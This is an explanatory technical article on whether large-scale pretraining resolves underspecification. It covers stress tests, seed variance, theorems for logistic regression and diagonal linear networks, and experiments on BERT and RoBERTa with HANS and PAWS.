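# Does Large-Scale Pretraining Resolve Underspecification in Downstream Tasks?

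## What underspecification is and why pretraining might remove it

A procedure for producing a machine-learning model is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data (examples set aside from training) but behave differently on other kinds of input. Pretraining is a long first training run on a large, general dataset. Developers then adapt the model to the task they care about, called the downstream task. A common hope is that, with pretraining, the procedure will return only models that behave as the developers intended on those other kinds of input too.

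*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the problem. Someone trains a classifier on red squares and blue circles, then gives it a blue square. A classifier that sorts by colour puts the blue square with the circles, and one that sorts by shape puts it with the red squares. Both fit the training data perfectly, and both would score 100% on a held-out test, which also contains only red squares and blue circles. Collecting more of these examples would not distinguish the two classifiers.

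### The set of equally good models

The usual definition comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which first circulated in 2020. Their unit of analysis is the pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. The pipeline searches a class of predictors $\mathcal{F}$ for one with low risk on the training distribution $P$, where the risk of a predictor $f$ is its average loss:

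$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $f(X)$ when the answer is $Y$. A held-out test estimates the same risk because its examples also come from $P$. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of predictors whose risk is at or near the lowest attainable. If $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains predictors that behave differently on distributions other than $P$, the pipeline is underspecified. Neither training nor validation can distinguish these predictors, so the pipeline returns an arbitrary one.

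The coloured shapes fit this description. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a larger version of the puzzle. They proved that networks that sort by colour and networks that sort by shape both fit the ambiguous data, and that no network can belong to both groups, because a function can't give the same blue square two different labels.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification less formally, as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Whether a model meets the unenforced requirements may depend on something as trivial as the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data.

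Underspecification complicates model selection. Researchers call test data in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that when a task is underspecified, a model with better ID performance need not have better OOD performance, so ID scores are not a reliable way to choose a model for use elsewhere.

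### When the data reward the wrong rule

A model can also fail in use because its pipeline is misspecified rather than underspecified, which is also called structural failure. Suppose the training set had also held some blue squares, all labelled "circle", while the user wanted the model to classify by shape. Colour would then predict the labels better than shape, instead of equally well, so the best-scoring model would be the wrong one.

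D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with ink marks on skin. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them, so ink in clinical photographs correlates with the diagnosis. The underlying study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested a commercial neural network, trained with more than 120,000 images, on 130 lesions photographed with and without violet marker. On the 107 benign moles, specificity (the share correctly passed as harmless) fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the marked images to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%.

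Ink is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations that matter. If using ink improves held-out accuracy, every well-trained model should use it, and a better optimiser will only make the model rely on it more. It is less certain that ink improved accuracy here than the textbook use of the case suggests. The network separated melanomas from moles almost perfectly on the cropped images, so perhaps a network that ignored ink would have scored just as well in training. The failure would then count as underspecification. The study examined only one trained network, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

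Training several models would help distinguish underspecification from misspecification, which is why variation between identically trained models matters so much in this literature. Under misspecification, the data push every run towards the same bad rule, so the runs should fail in the same way, whereas under underspecification they can learn different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. If ten models differ only in their seed and match each other on held-out data, but diverge on lesions marked with ink, the pipeline did not determine how the model treats ink. D'Amour and colleagues found such divergence in image classification, medical imaging and language processing, including in pretrained models.

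The distinction also affects what we can reasonably expect of pretraining. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the task's own dataset. If pretraining fails to overcome misleading data, that is therefore weak evidence about whether it resolves ambiguous data.

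### Measuring the differences

Researchers cannot tell from ordinary test accuracy which member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ a pipeline has returned, so they use stress tests, which are evaluations built to show which rule a model has learned. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types of stress test.

A stratified test breaks the results down by subgroup. In the training set of Waterbirds, a widely used dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. The few mismatched pictures are the minority examples, and accuracy on such pictures shows how much a model relies on the background. A shifted test changes the whole test distribution, for instance from photographs to sketches. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the prediction changes, as the dermatology study did with its marker pen.

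Stress tests have faults too. The best-known one for image models uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, much like the blue square. Its score, called "shape bias", is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) re-examined the test's 1,280 images, which were made from only 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources, and found some in which shape and texture were not cleanly separated. The score also excludes answers that match neither, so a model that is usually wrong can still have a high shape bias.

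Spread across seeds needs similar care, because part of it is sampling noise. Two equally good models will get different borderline examples right, and on a finite test set their scores will differ by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, worked out how to subtract the luck. If a test set $S$ has $n$ examples, an unbiased estimate of the true variance in error between runs is

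$$\hat\sigma^2_S = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the test set and $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if the run gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum is the variance that would appear if the runs made their mistakes independently, example by example, and only the excess over it counts as a real difference in quality. Jordan trained 1,000 identical networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Their true standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. That is more than seven times as much, and on the ordinary test alone the networks would have looked interchangeable.

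The gap does not always appear. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts such as new reviewers or new wildlife cameras, the average standard deviation was 2.6% on OOD data and 2.0% on ID data, excluding two datasets whose OOD scores came from small subgroups. *WILDS* suggests that the figures may be close because the benchmark supplies training data from several sources and an OOD validation set for choosing models. If so, both pretraining and more varied task data can narrow the choice of model.

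### What pretraining could add

In pretraining, a model typically learns to predict missing words in a great deal of text, name the objects in millions of photographs, or match pictures to captions. The pretrained model can then be applied to a downstream task in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on the task's data, changing all or most of the weights. Linear probing freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a new final layer. Zero-shot use involves no training on the task, and the model answers from the user's description of the task in words.

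Pretraining might help because the task data do not determine whether a model should rely on colour or shape, so something else must. Before it sees any task data, a model pretrained on millions of images already tends to prefer some rules over others that fit those data equally well. In statistical terms, this tendency is a prior. D'Amour and Heller list pretraining among the strategies that might improve performance on stress tests.

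In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) made an early version of this argument for much smaller networks. They divided the space of possible weights into regions so that training from anywhere in a region ends at the same solution. Compared with random initialization, pretraining changes the probability of starting in each region, which acts as a prior over solutions even without an added term in the training objective. Experiments on handwritten digits, with up to 400 seeds per configuration, were consistent with this. Pretrained networks had lower average test error and varied less between runs, most visibly in the deeper networks. But these were in-distribution tests, so they don't directly show which rule the networks would follow on unfamiliar input.

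Erhan and colleagues also noted that the method helps only to the extent that learning $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, is useful for learning $P(Y|X)$, the distribution of the label given the input. In the example of squares and circles, pretraining on more unlabelled red squares and blue circles would be useless, because colour would still always match shape. Pretraining on a broad collection of images would teach a network that colour and shape can vary independently and that blue squares exist, but not that the label refers to shape. For that, the pretraining data would need some sign of what people usually mean, such as captions that call a square a square whatever its colour.

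To resolve underspecification, a prior must make the competing cues available and favor the right one, and evidence that it does the first is not evidence that it does the second. Tamkin and colleagues found evidence of availability when they fitted linear classifiers to the inner representations of image models. Combinations of bird and background were far easier to separate in pretrained models than in untrained ones. In their main experiments, however, the preference for the right cue came from correct labels supplied for the examples the model flagged as least certain.

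Later work on modern image networks supports the idea that a pretrained start restricts where training can end. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) fine-tuned pairs of models separately from the same pretrained weights, then evaluated models on the straight line between their weights. Performance did not collapse along that line, which suggests that both models had settled in one flat region of the loss landscape. According to a survey, *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), such models also make similar mistakes, whereas models trained from random starts make different ones. This similarity is encouraging for the idea that pretraining picks the intended rule, but also slightly worrying, because the models can agree and still be wrong.

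### Three possible answers

Pretraining might remove underspecification, leave it in place, or move it to an earlier stage, so that the pretraining data and the pretraining run determine which model training returns when the task data do not. These three possibilities lead to different predictions, as follows.

| If pretraining... | Average OOD accuracy | Spread across seeds | Source of the remaining errors |
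|---|---|---|---|
| removes the freedom | rises close to ID accuracy | small, for new fine-tuning runs and new pretraining runs alike | hard or mislabelled inputs, with no wrong rule behind them |
| leaves the freedom | may rise, since better features help every rule | about as wide across fine-tuning runs as among models trained from scratch | arbitrary choices in fine-tuning, so errors differ from copy to copy |
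| moves the freedom | rises where the pretraining data favour the intended rule, and stalls or falls where they favour another | narrow across fine-tuning runs; possibly wide across pretraining runs | the pretraining data or run, so all copies of one pretrained model share the errors |

The answer may differ between tasks, and no single column decides it. Higher average OOD accuracy is compatible with all three rows. A narrow spread across fine-tuning runs is evidence against the claim that pretraining leaves the freedom in place, but it does not show whether pretraining removed that freedom or only moved it. Telling these apart requires changing the pretraining itself or tracing the errors back to it. Even repeating the pretraining with new seeds may still give a narrow spread if the choice now depends on the pretraining data, since every run would learn the same preference.

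A small spread between training runs does not show that a model has learned the right rule. Scimeca and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that had no pretraining. They trained the networks on simple images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where the cues disagreed. The networks relied mostly on colour, and their accuracy was near 100% when answers were scored by it. For two of the three network designs, accuracy by any other cue was 33.3%, the level expected from guessing. Results varied little across ten initialisations. On photographs of faces, networks tended to favour ethnicity over gender and age. Scimeca and colleagues propose that solutions using simple cues take up far more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random start nearly always ends in one.

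A developer who wanted a shape classifier would have got ten colour classifiers that agreed closely. $\mathcal{F}^*$ was no smaller in that experiment, but the pipeline kept selecting similar classifiers from it. Variation across seeds is therefore good evidence that a task is underspecified, but a lack of variation shows only that something consistently determines which classifier is selected, and it may be the wrong thing.

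Large pretrained models can interpret an underspecified task consistently without interpreting it as the user intended. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave code-writing language models programming tasks with underspecified descriptions and sampled ten programs for each task. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, all ten programs were semantically indistinguishable in 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model. The models often missed the intended reading, and when all ten programs agreed, a user could not have discovered by comparing them that the description was incomplete.

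## Theory: what a pretrained starting point can decide

If pretraining acts as a prior, as Erhan and colleagues proposed, we should be able to work out in theory which choices that prior can determine. The answer is known exactly for linear models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved it for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and used it to guide their experiments on image models.

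### What training cannot change

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If $x$ is an input with $d$ features and $w$ is the list of weights, the score is $w^\top x$, and the sign of the score is the predicted label $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. Training searches for the weights that minimise the logistic loss over the task's dataset $S_{\text{ref}}$:

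$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)\in S_{\text{ref}}} \log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right)$$

Gradient descent begins at some initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which may be random or pretrained, and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in S_{\text{ref}}} \frac{y}{1+e^{\,y\,w^\top x}}\;x$$

The fraction is a number, so every step is a weighted sum of training inputs. Suppose those inputs all lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ with fewer than $d$ dimensions. The initial weights then have a part inside $W_{\text{ref}}$ and a part orthogonal to it. Training never changes the orthogonal part, because every step lies in $W_{\text{ref}}$. The orthogonal part also doesn't affect the training loss, because its dot product with every training input is zero.

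Inside $W_{\text{ref}}$ the loss is strictly convex, so it has at most one lowest point. If that point exists, call it $w^*_{\text{ref}}$. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any start. Putting the two parts together gives Theorem 4.1 of Cohen-Wang and colleagues:

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the task data, and the second depends only on the starting point, $w_{\text{init}}$. Pretraining sets $w_{\text{init}}$, so it can affect only the second term.

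The theorem requires the inputs to lie in a proper subspace, since otherwise the second term is zero. It also requires the loss to attain its minimum, which is impossible if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling those weights would lower the loss again, so training keeps enlarging them without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights then approach, very slowly, the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The part of the weights inherited from the starting point keeps its size while the rest grows, so its relative influence usually fades.

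Regression with squared error avoids this problem, because a perfect fit has finite weights. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the same argument about sums of inputs to show that gradient descent on such a task ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. A related lemma in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers directions in which the fine-tuning data do not vary. Both results assume training without regularization. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink the part inherited from pretraining towards zero.

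### A worked example

Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with photographs of cats and dogs. In one case, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. In another, every training photograph dates from daytime. Both can go into a single model with three features:

- Shape is $+1$ for a cat-like outline and $-1$ for a dog-like one. It matches the animal in 80% of the training photographs.
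- Background is $+1$ indoors and $-1$ outdoors. It matches the animal (indoors for cats, outdoors for dogs) in 90% of them.
- Night is 1 in a photograph taken at night and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 throughout training.

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, and independent errors in shape and background, the best weights are $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for shape and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for background. Training reaches these two values from any starting point. The night weight keeps its starting value because its gradient is always zero.

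The table compares three random starts with two pretrained checkpoints (saved sets of weights). Each checkpoint supplies all three initial weights. The accuracies are based on the assumption that shape and background match the animal as often at night as by day.

| Start | Final shape weight | Final background weight | Final night weight | Score for a cat-like outline, outdoors, at night | Accuracy at night |
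|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed 1 | 1.39 | 2.20 | −0.8 | −1.61 (dog) | 90% |
| Random seed 2 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.3 | −0.51 (dog) | 90% |
| Random seed 3 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.1 | +0.29 (cat) | 85% |
| Checkpoint A, every run | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0 | −0.81 (dog) | 90% |
| Checkpoint B, every run | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2 | +1.19 (cat) | 85% |

All five models make the same predictions by day. Darkness is unrelated to which animal is shown here, so the right night weight is 0. The models trained from random starts miss that value by different amounts, so they disagree at night. Runs from the same checkpoint agree closely with each other, but only those from checkpoint A have the right weight. Those from checkpoint B mistake 28% of dogs for cats at night instead of 10%. A checkpoint could acquire such a weight if most of the night photographs in its pretraining data showed cats.

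Reliance on the background, by contrast, is misspecification, and no choice of starting weights can repair it once training has converged. Suppose the models are deployed where 90% of users' cats are outdoors and 90% of their dogs are indoors, the reverse of the training data. All five models drop to 10% accuracy because background outweighs shape, while a model that used shape alone would still score 80%. Starting from a checkpoint that ignored backgrounds wouldn't help, because fine-tuning would raise its background weight to 2.20.

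The reversal is an in-support shift, which only changes how often familiar kinds of input occur. The move from day to night is an out-of-support shift, which introduces a kind of input absent from training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that pretraining can help only with out-of-support shifts. It cannot help with all of them, because the theorem is about the subspace that the training inputs span, which can include kinds of input absent from training. For example, a dog-like outline indoors has the same feature values as a cat-like outline outdoors, with the signs flipped. Even if training had included no dog-like outlines indoors, the photographs of cat-like outlines outdoors would have determined the model's response to them.

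In the example of red squares and blue circles, the starting point does affect which feature the classifier uses. If red and square are coded as $+1$ and blue and circle as $-1$, the two features are always equal in training, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. The score for a blue square is the shape weight minus the colour weight, so training doesn't change it. If the shape weight starts larger than the colour weight, the result is a shape classifier, however long training lasts. This holds even though the classes are separable and the weights keep growing, because the growth is equal in both weights and cancels out on a blue square.

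In this setting pretraining moves the freedom. As many sets of weights fit the task data as before, and the start selects one of them. To see where the selection comes from, apply the theorem twice. Suppose pretraining uses the same features and the same kind of loss, and its inputs span a subspace $W_{\text{pre}}$ that contains $W_{\text{ref}}$. Then

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w^*_{\text{pre}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{pre}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{seed}}$$

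where $w^*_{\text{pre}}$ depends on the pretraining data and $w_{\text{seed}}$ is the random start of the pretraining run. If the pretraining data include night photographs, they set the night weight. If they don't, the weight is left over from the pretraining seed. Every model fine-tuned from that checkpoint would share it, and a second pretraining run would give a different one.

### When the network can change its features

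Logistic regression uses fixed features, but a neural network learns its own and can keep changing them during fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026, ICML) studies this in diagonal linear networks. Each feature in these networks has its own pair of weights, one in the first layer and one in the output layer, and their product is the feature's coefficient $\beta_d$. (The full model has a positive and a negative pair for each feature, so that $\beta_d$ can start at zero.) The output is still linear in the input, but a coefficient changes faster if its weights are already large. Fine-tuning can therefore change the coefficient of a feature faster if pretraining has strengthened that feature.

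In this setup, the network first trains to zero error on a pretraining task. It then keeps its first layer, while its output weights are reset to a fixed size $\gamma$ and a rebalancing step makes its output exactly zero. Fine-tuning then runs to zero error on the new task. Only the sizes of the first-layer weights carry information from one stage to the next. The result also depends on two settings from before pretraining, the overall size of the initial weights, $c$, and $\lambda$, which runs from $-1$ to $1$ and is positive when the first layer starts out larger than the second.

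Many coefficient vectors fit the fine-tuning data. The network ends at the one with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

$$q_k(z) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{k}-\sqrt{k+4z^2}+2z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_{d}/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2$$

and $\hat\beta_d$ is the feature's coefficient at the end of pretraining. A larger $\hat\beta_d$ gives a larger $k_d$, which makes the feature cheaper to use. With $c = 0.001$ and $\lambda = \gamma = 0$, a coefficient of 1 costs about 0.23 on a feature whose pretrained coefficient was 1, and about 2.95 on a feature that pretraining left at zero.

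For the squares and circles, this penalty decides between colour and shape, which fit the data equally well. The total penalty is lowest when the shape and colour coefficients are in the ratio $\sqrt{k_{\text{shape}}} : \sqrt{k_{\text{colour}}}$. With the settings above, that ratio is about 500 to 1 in favour of shape if pretraining gave shape a coefficient of 1 and colour a coefficient of 0. If pretraining had used colour instead, the result would be a colour classifier.

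Anguita and colleagues also derived the generalisation error, meaning the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the true ones. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked the results against simulations. Take random inputs, labels without noise, a very large number of features, and $\alpha$ fine-tuning examples per feature. The average squared error per feature, $p$, then satisfies

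$$p = \sum_j \pi_j\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat\beta(\beta^*+\eta;\,k,\theta)-\beta^*\right)^2\right],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\,p/\alpha)$$

Here $j$ runs over kinds of feature, such as those that both tasks use and those that only the new task uses, and $\pi_j$ is the share of features of each kind. $\beta^*$ is a true coefficient. The function $\hat\beta(y;k,\theta)$ gives the $\beta$ that minimises $(y-\beta)^2/2\theta + q_k(\beta)$, and a second equation of the same type determines $\theta$. In effect, the network receives a noisy measurement of each true coefficient and shrinks it according to the penalty. The error $p$ appears on both sides because errors on the other features add noise to each measurement. Extra examples reduce this noise. Pretraining helps if it has lowered the penalty on features that the new task needs.

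Whether the network reuses its features or refines them depends on the initial settings. A network is called "lazy" when its features barely change during training and "rich" when it learns a small set of task-specific ones. A penalty that depends on pretraining as strongly as possible cannot also favour sparse solutions (those that use few features) as strongly as possible.

| Regime | Settings | What fine-tuning does | Task it suits best |
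|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, depends on pretraining | small $c$, $\lambda$ near 1 | reuses pretrained features with little change | one that needs the same features as pretraining |
| Rich, depends on pretraining | small $c$, intermediate $\lambda$ | reuses pretrained features and narrows them down | one that needs some of the pretrained features |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\lambda$ near −1, $\gamma$ near 0 | learns a small set of features afresh | one that needs different features |
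| Lazy, independent of pretraining | large $c$ or large $\gamma$ | spreads weight over many features | none of the three tasks above |

The last row is the most surprising for the claim that pretraining settles ambiguity, because it shows that starting from a pretrained model doesn't guarantee that pretraining affects the result. If $\gamma$ is very large, it dominates the other term in $\sqrt{k_d}$, and every feature is penalized about equally. Colour and shape would then get equal coefficients whatever the model had learned in pretraining, and the score for a blue square would be close to zero.

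Anguita and colleagues reset the output to zero as a simplification, because the network would otherwise also favour coefficients with the same sign as before, which would obscure the effect of shared features. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) leaves the pretrained predictor in place. When the two layers start out almost equal in size, a feature that pretraining did not use adds $|\beta_d|$ to the main part of the penalty. An inherited feature adds nothing if its coefficient keeps its sign, and $2|\beta_d|$ if the sign flips.

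Their result also shows how much task data a good prior can save. Suppose $s$ of the $d$ features are relevant, pretraining missed $m$ of those or gave them the wrong sign, and it also picked up $f_0$ irrelevant ones. For independent random inputs and labels without noise, the number of examples sufficient to recover the true coefficients grows as

$$s + f_0 + m\log d$$

With a million features, 100 of them relevant, and no irrelevant ones inherited, the sum is about 1,480 if pretraining found none of the relevant features and about 170 if it missed only five. (The true requirement is some constant multiple of these figures.)

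With noisy labels, training has to stop early to avoid fitting the noise. Declèves and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the stopped network has found every relevant feature and added no new irrelevant ones. However, it may still use irrelevant features inherited from pretraining, and more data cannot in general remove them. This failure is worse than any in Theorem 4.1, where fully converged training corrects every weight that the task data can determine.

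### What may fail in deep networks

In Theorem 4.1, the night weight keeps its initial value because no daytime photograph affects it. In a deep network, day and night photographs pass through the same weights, so a step that improves the daytime predictions usually changes the night-time ones too. The theorem has a partial counterpart for networks whose features barely change during training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that a linearised network ends at the zero-loss weights nearest to its initial ones. But staying close to the initial weights does not guarantee that a network keeps its initial behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features.

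The claim that pretraining can't repair misspecification also assumes that the features are fixed. Suppose pretraining improved the shape feature so that it matched the animal in 99% of the training photographs instead of 80%. Its best weight would rise to $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$. The background weight would still be 2.20, now too small to overrule shape, so accuracy after the reversal would be 99% instead of 10%. The theorem compares different starts for one set of features, so it doesn't cover the benefit of better features. How often pretraining helps in this way is an empirical question. In the experiments of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pretrained image models gained little on in-support shifts.

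The diagonal-network theory mostly assumes that pretraining recovers its own task perfectly, but limited data can weaken the prior that pretraining provides. When Anguita and colleagues gave pretraining fewer examples than features, its signal became weaker, and a negative $\lambda$, which lets the network refine what it has learned, could help even when the two tasks used the same features. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) reports that in very wide networks, limited pretraining data add noise to the learned features, which can cancel the benefit of transfer. It also reports that very strong feature learning in pretraining is harmful, because in the extreme case the network retains only the single direction that its pretraining task needed and loses other cues that the downstream task may depend on.

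Some of the theory carries over to real networks. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet, a standard image network, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random pairs. As predicted, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy, although the ordering of the settings was not always consistent. An earlier paper, Lippl and Lindsey's *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023), found that shrinking a ResNet's weights before fine-tuning also helped. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, did not benefit, and they already seemed to rely on a small part of their pretrained features. These experiments support the account of how networks reuse features. But they measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so they don't show which rule a network follows when two cues predict different labels.

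The worked example assumed that the checkpoint supplied every weight, so all the runs from it agreed. Developers who adapt a model to a new set of labels usually have to add a final layer, often with random weights. If they train only that layer, Theorem 4.1 applies to it with the frozen features as inputs, provided its two conditions hold. The layer then keeps its random initial weights in any direction that the training images' features do not span, and those weights differ between seeds. Two linear probes on the same checkpoint could therefore disagree about night photographs even though their features are identical. Starting the final layer at zero would remove that source of disagreement.

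## Comparisons with language models trained from scratch

We can use theory to work out what a pretrained start determines in a linear model, but for deep networks we have to train some with pretraining and some without, then compare them on unfamiliar input. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported an encouraging early result for language in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. Using seven datasets, they trained each model on one kind of text and tested it on another, such as training on critics' short film reviews and testing on long reviews from ordinary viewers. The pretrained models included BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which has the same design but learned from about ten times as much text. Both are Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The older models included LSTMs, which read a sentence one word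 at a time, and "bag-of-words" models, which ignore word order.

Pretrained models usually lost less performance than models trained from scratch when tested on text that differed from the task's training data. On a test of sentence similarity, an LSTM's performance fell by over 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Larger versions of BERT did not narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. RoBERTa did better than the large BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to its larger and more diverse pretraining data.

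This comparison has a weak baseline. None of the thirteen models was a Transformer trained from scratch, so the results mix the effects of pretraining and a better architecture. Most of the older models were also partly pretrained, because they started from ready-made word vectors. GloVe, a popular set of these vectors, was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 3 billion for BERT. The shifts were also fairly mild. A rule such as "count the negative words" works tolerably on both short and long film reviews, so a small drop in performance doesn't show whether the model learned the intended rule.

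Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested how well ten models of the same kinds cope with wrong labels in the training data. They used two sets of film reviews and flipped some of the labels at random. With 30% flipped, the average accuracy of the Transformers fell from 94.25% to 80.39%, while that of the LSTMs fell only from 86.25% to 82.93%. However, the 80.39% average is identical to the score of BERT-base alone, which may be an error, and BERT-large (87.97%) and RoBERTa-large (88.65%) both scored higher than either LSTM. Still, BERT-base lost about eleven points and neither LSTM lost more than five, so better OOD accuracy does not guarantee better resistance to noise.

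### The word-overlap shortcut

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) added the missing baseline, a BERT trained from random initial weights. They also tested on examples where the intended rule and a known shortcut give different answers.

Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The standard training set, MNLI, has 393,000 such pairs, and when every word of a hypothesis also appears in its premise, the label is usually entailment. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager". A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words, without working out who did what to whom.

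HANS tests whether models rely on this shortcut. It contains 30,000 template-generated pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In half of them, the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not mean that the manager saw the tourists. A model that relies on word overlap predicts "entailment" every time and scores 50%.

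Tu and colleagues ran a parallel test on paraphrases. They trained models on QQP, a set of 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, where pairs with the same words usually mean the same thing. They then tested the models on PAWS, where small changes in word order alter the meaning. For example, swapping "smart" and "dumb" in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" produces a different question.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five seeds.

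| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised the same architecture's score on HANS from chance to 62.5%, and more text and a larger network raised it further. Pretraining had almost no effect on PAWS, where pretrained BERT-base scored lower than the same model without pretraining and every model scored below chance.

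The HANS gain was also unstable across seeds. BERT-base's standard deviation was 3.4 points on HANS and 0.1 on MNLI. Another experiment examined this pattern with 100 fine-tuned BERTs.

Pretrained models are also more accurate on MNLI, so their gain on HANS may merely reflect higher accuracy in general. ESIM, an older network without BERT's pretraining, offers some evidence against this explanation, since it beat the from-scratch BERT by ten points on MNLI and still scored 49.1% on HANS. But no model without pretraining got near 84% on MNLI, so this comparison can't rule the explanation out.

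### What the gain depended on

Tu and colleagues found that the grammar a model learns from gigabytes of text is not sufficient to explain how pretrained models avoid the shortcut. About 0.2% of MNLI, or 727 pairs, resembles the hard half of HANS, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. The pretrained models may have been learning from these minority examples.

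To test this, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and deleted them from the top down. When they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models trained from scratch. Deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others. (The 6.4% comes to about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, so pairs with merely high overlap must have been helping too.)

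The deletion made MNLI similar to the example of the red squares and blue circles. Among training pairs with high overlap, "shared words mean entailment" and "work out the meaning" now gave the same answers. The pretrained models had the same knowledge of grammar as before, but it did not lead them to learn the second rule. Pretraining had helped them learn more from rare evidence in the task data. A network trained from random weights learned nothing measurable from the minority examples, while BERT and RoBERTa learned a good deal from them.

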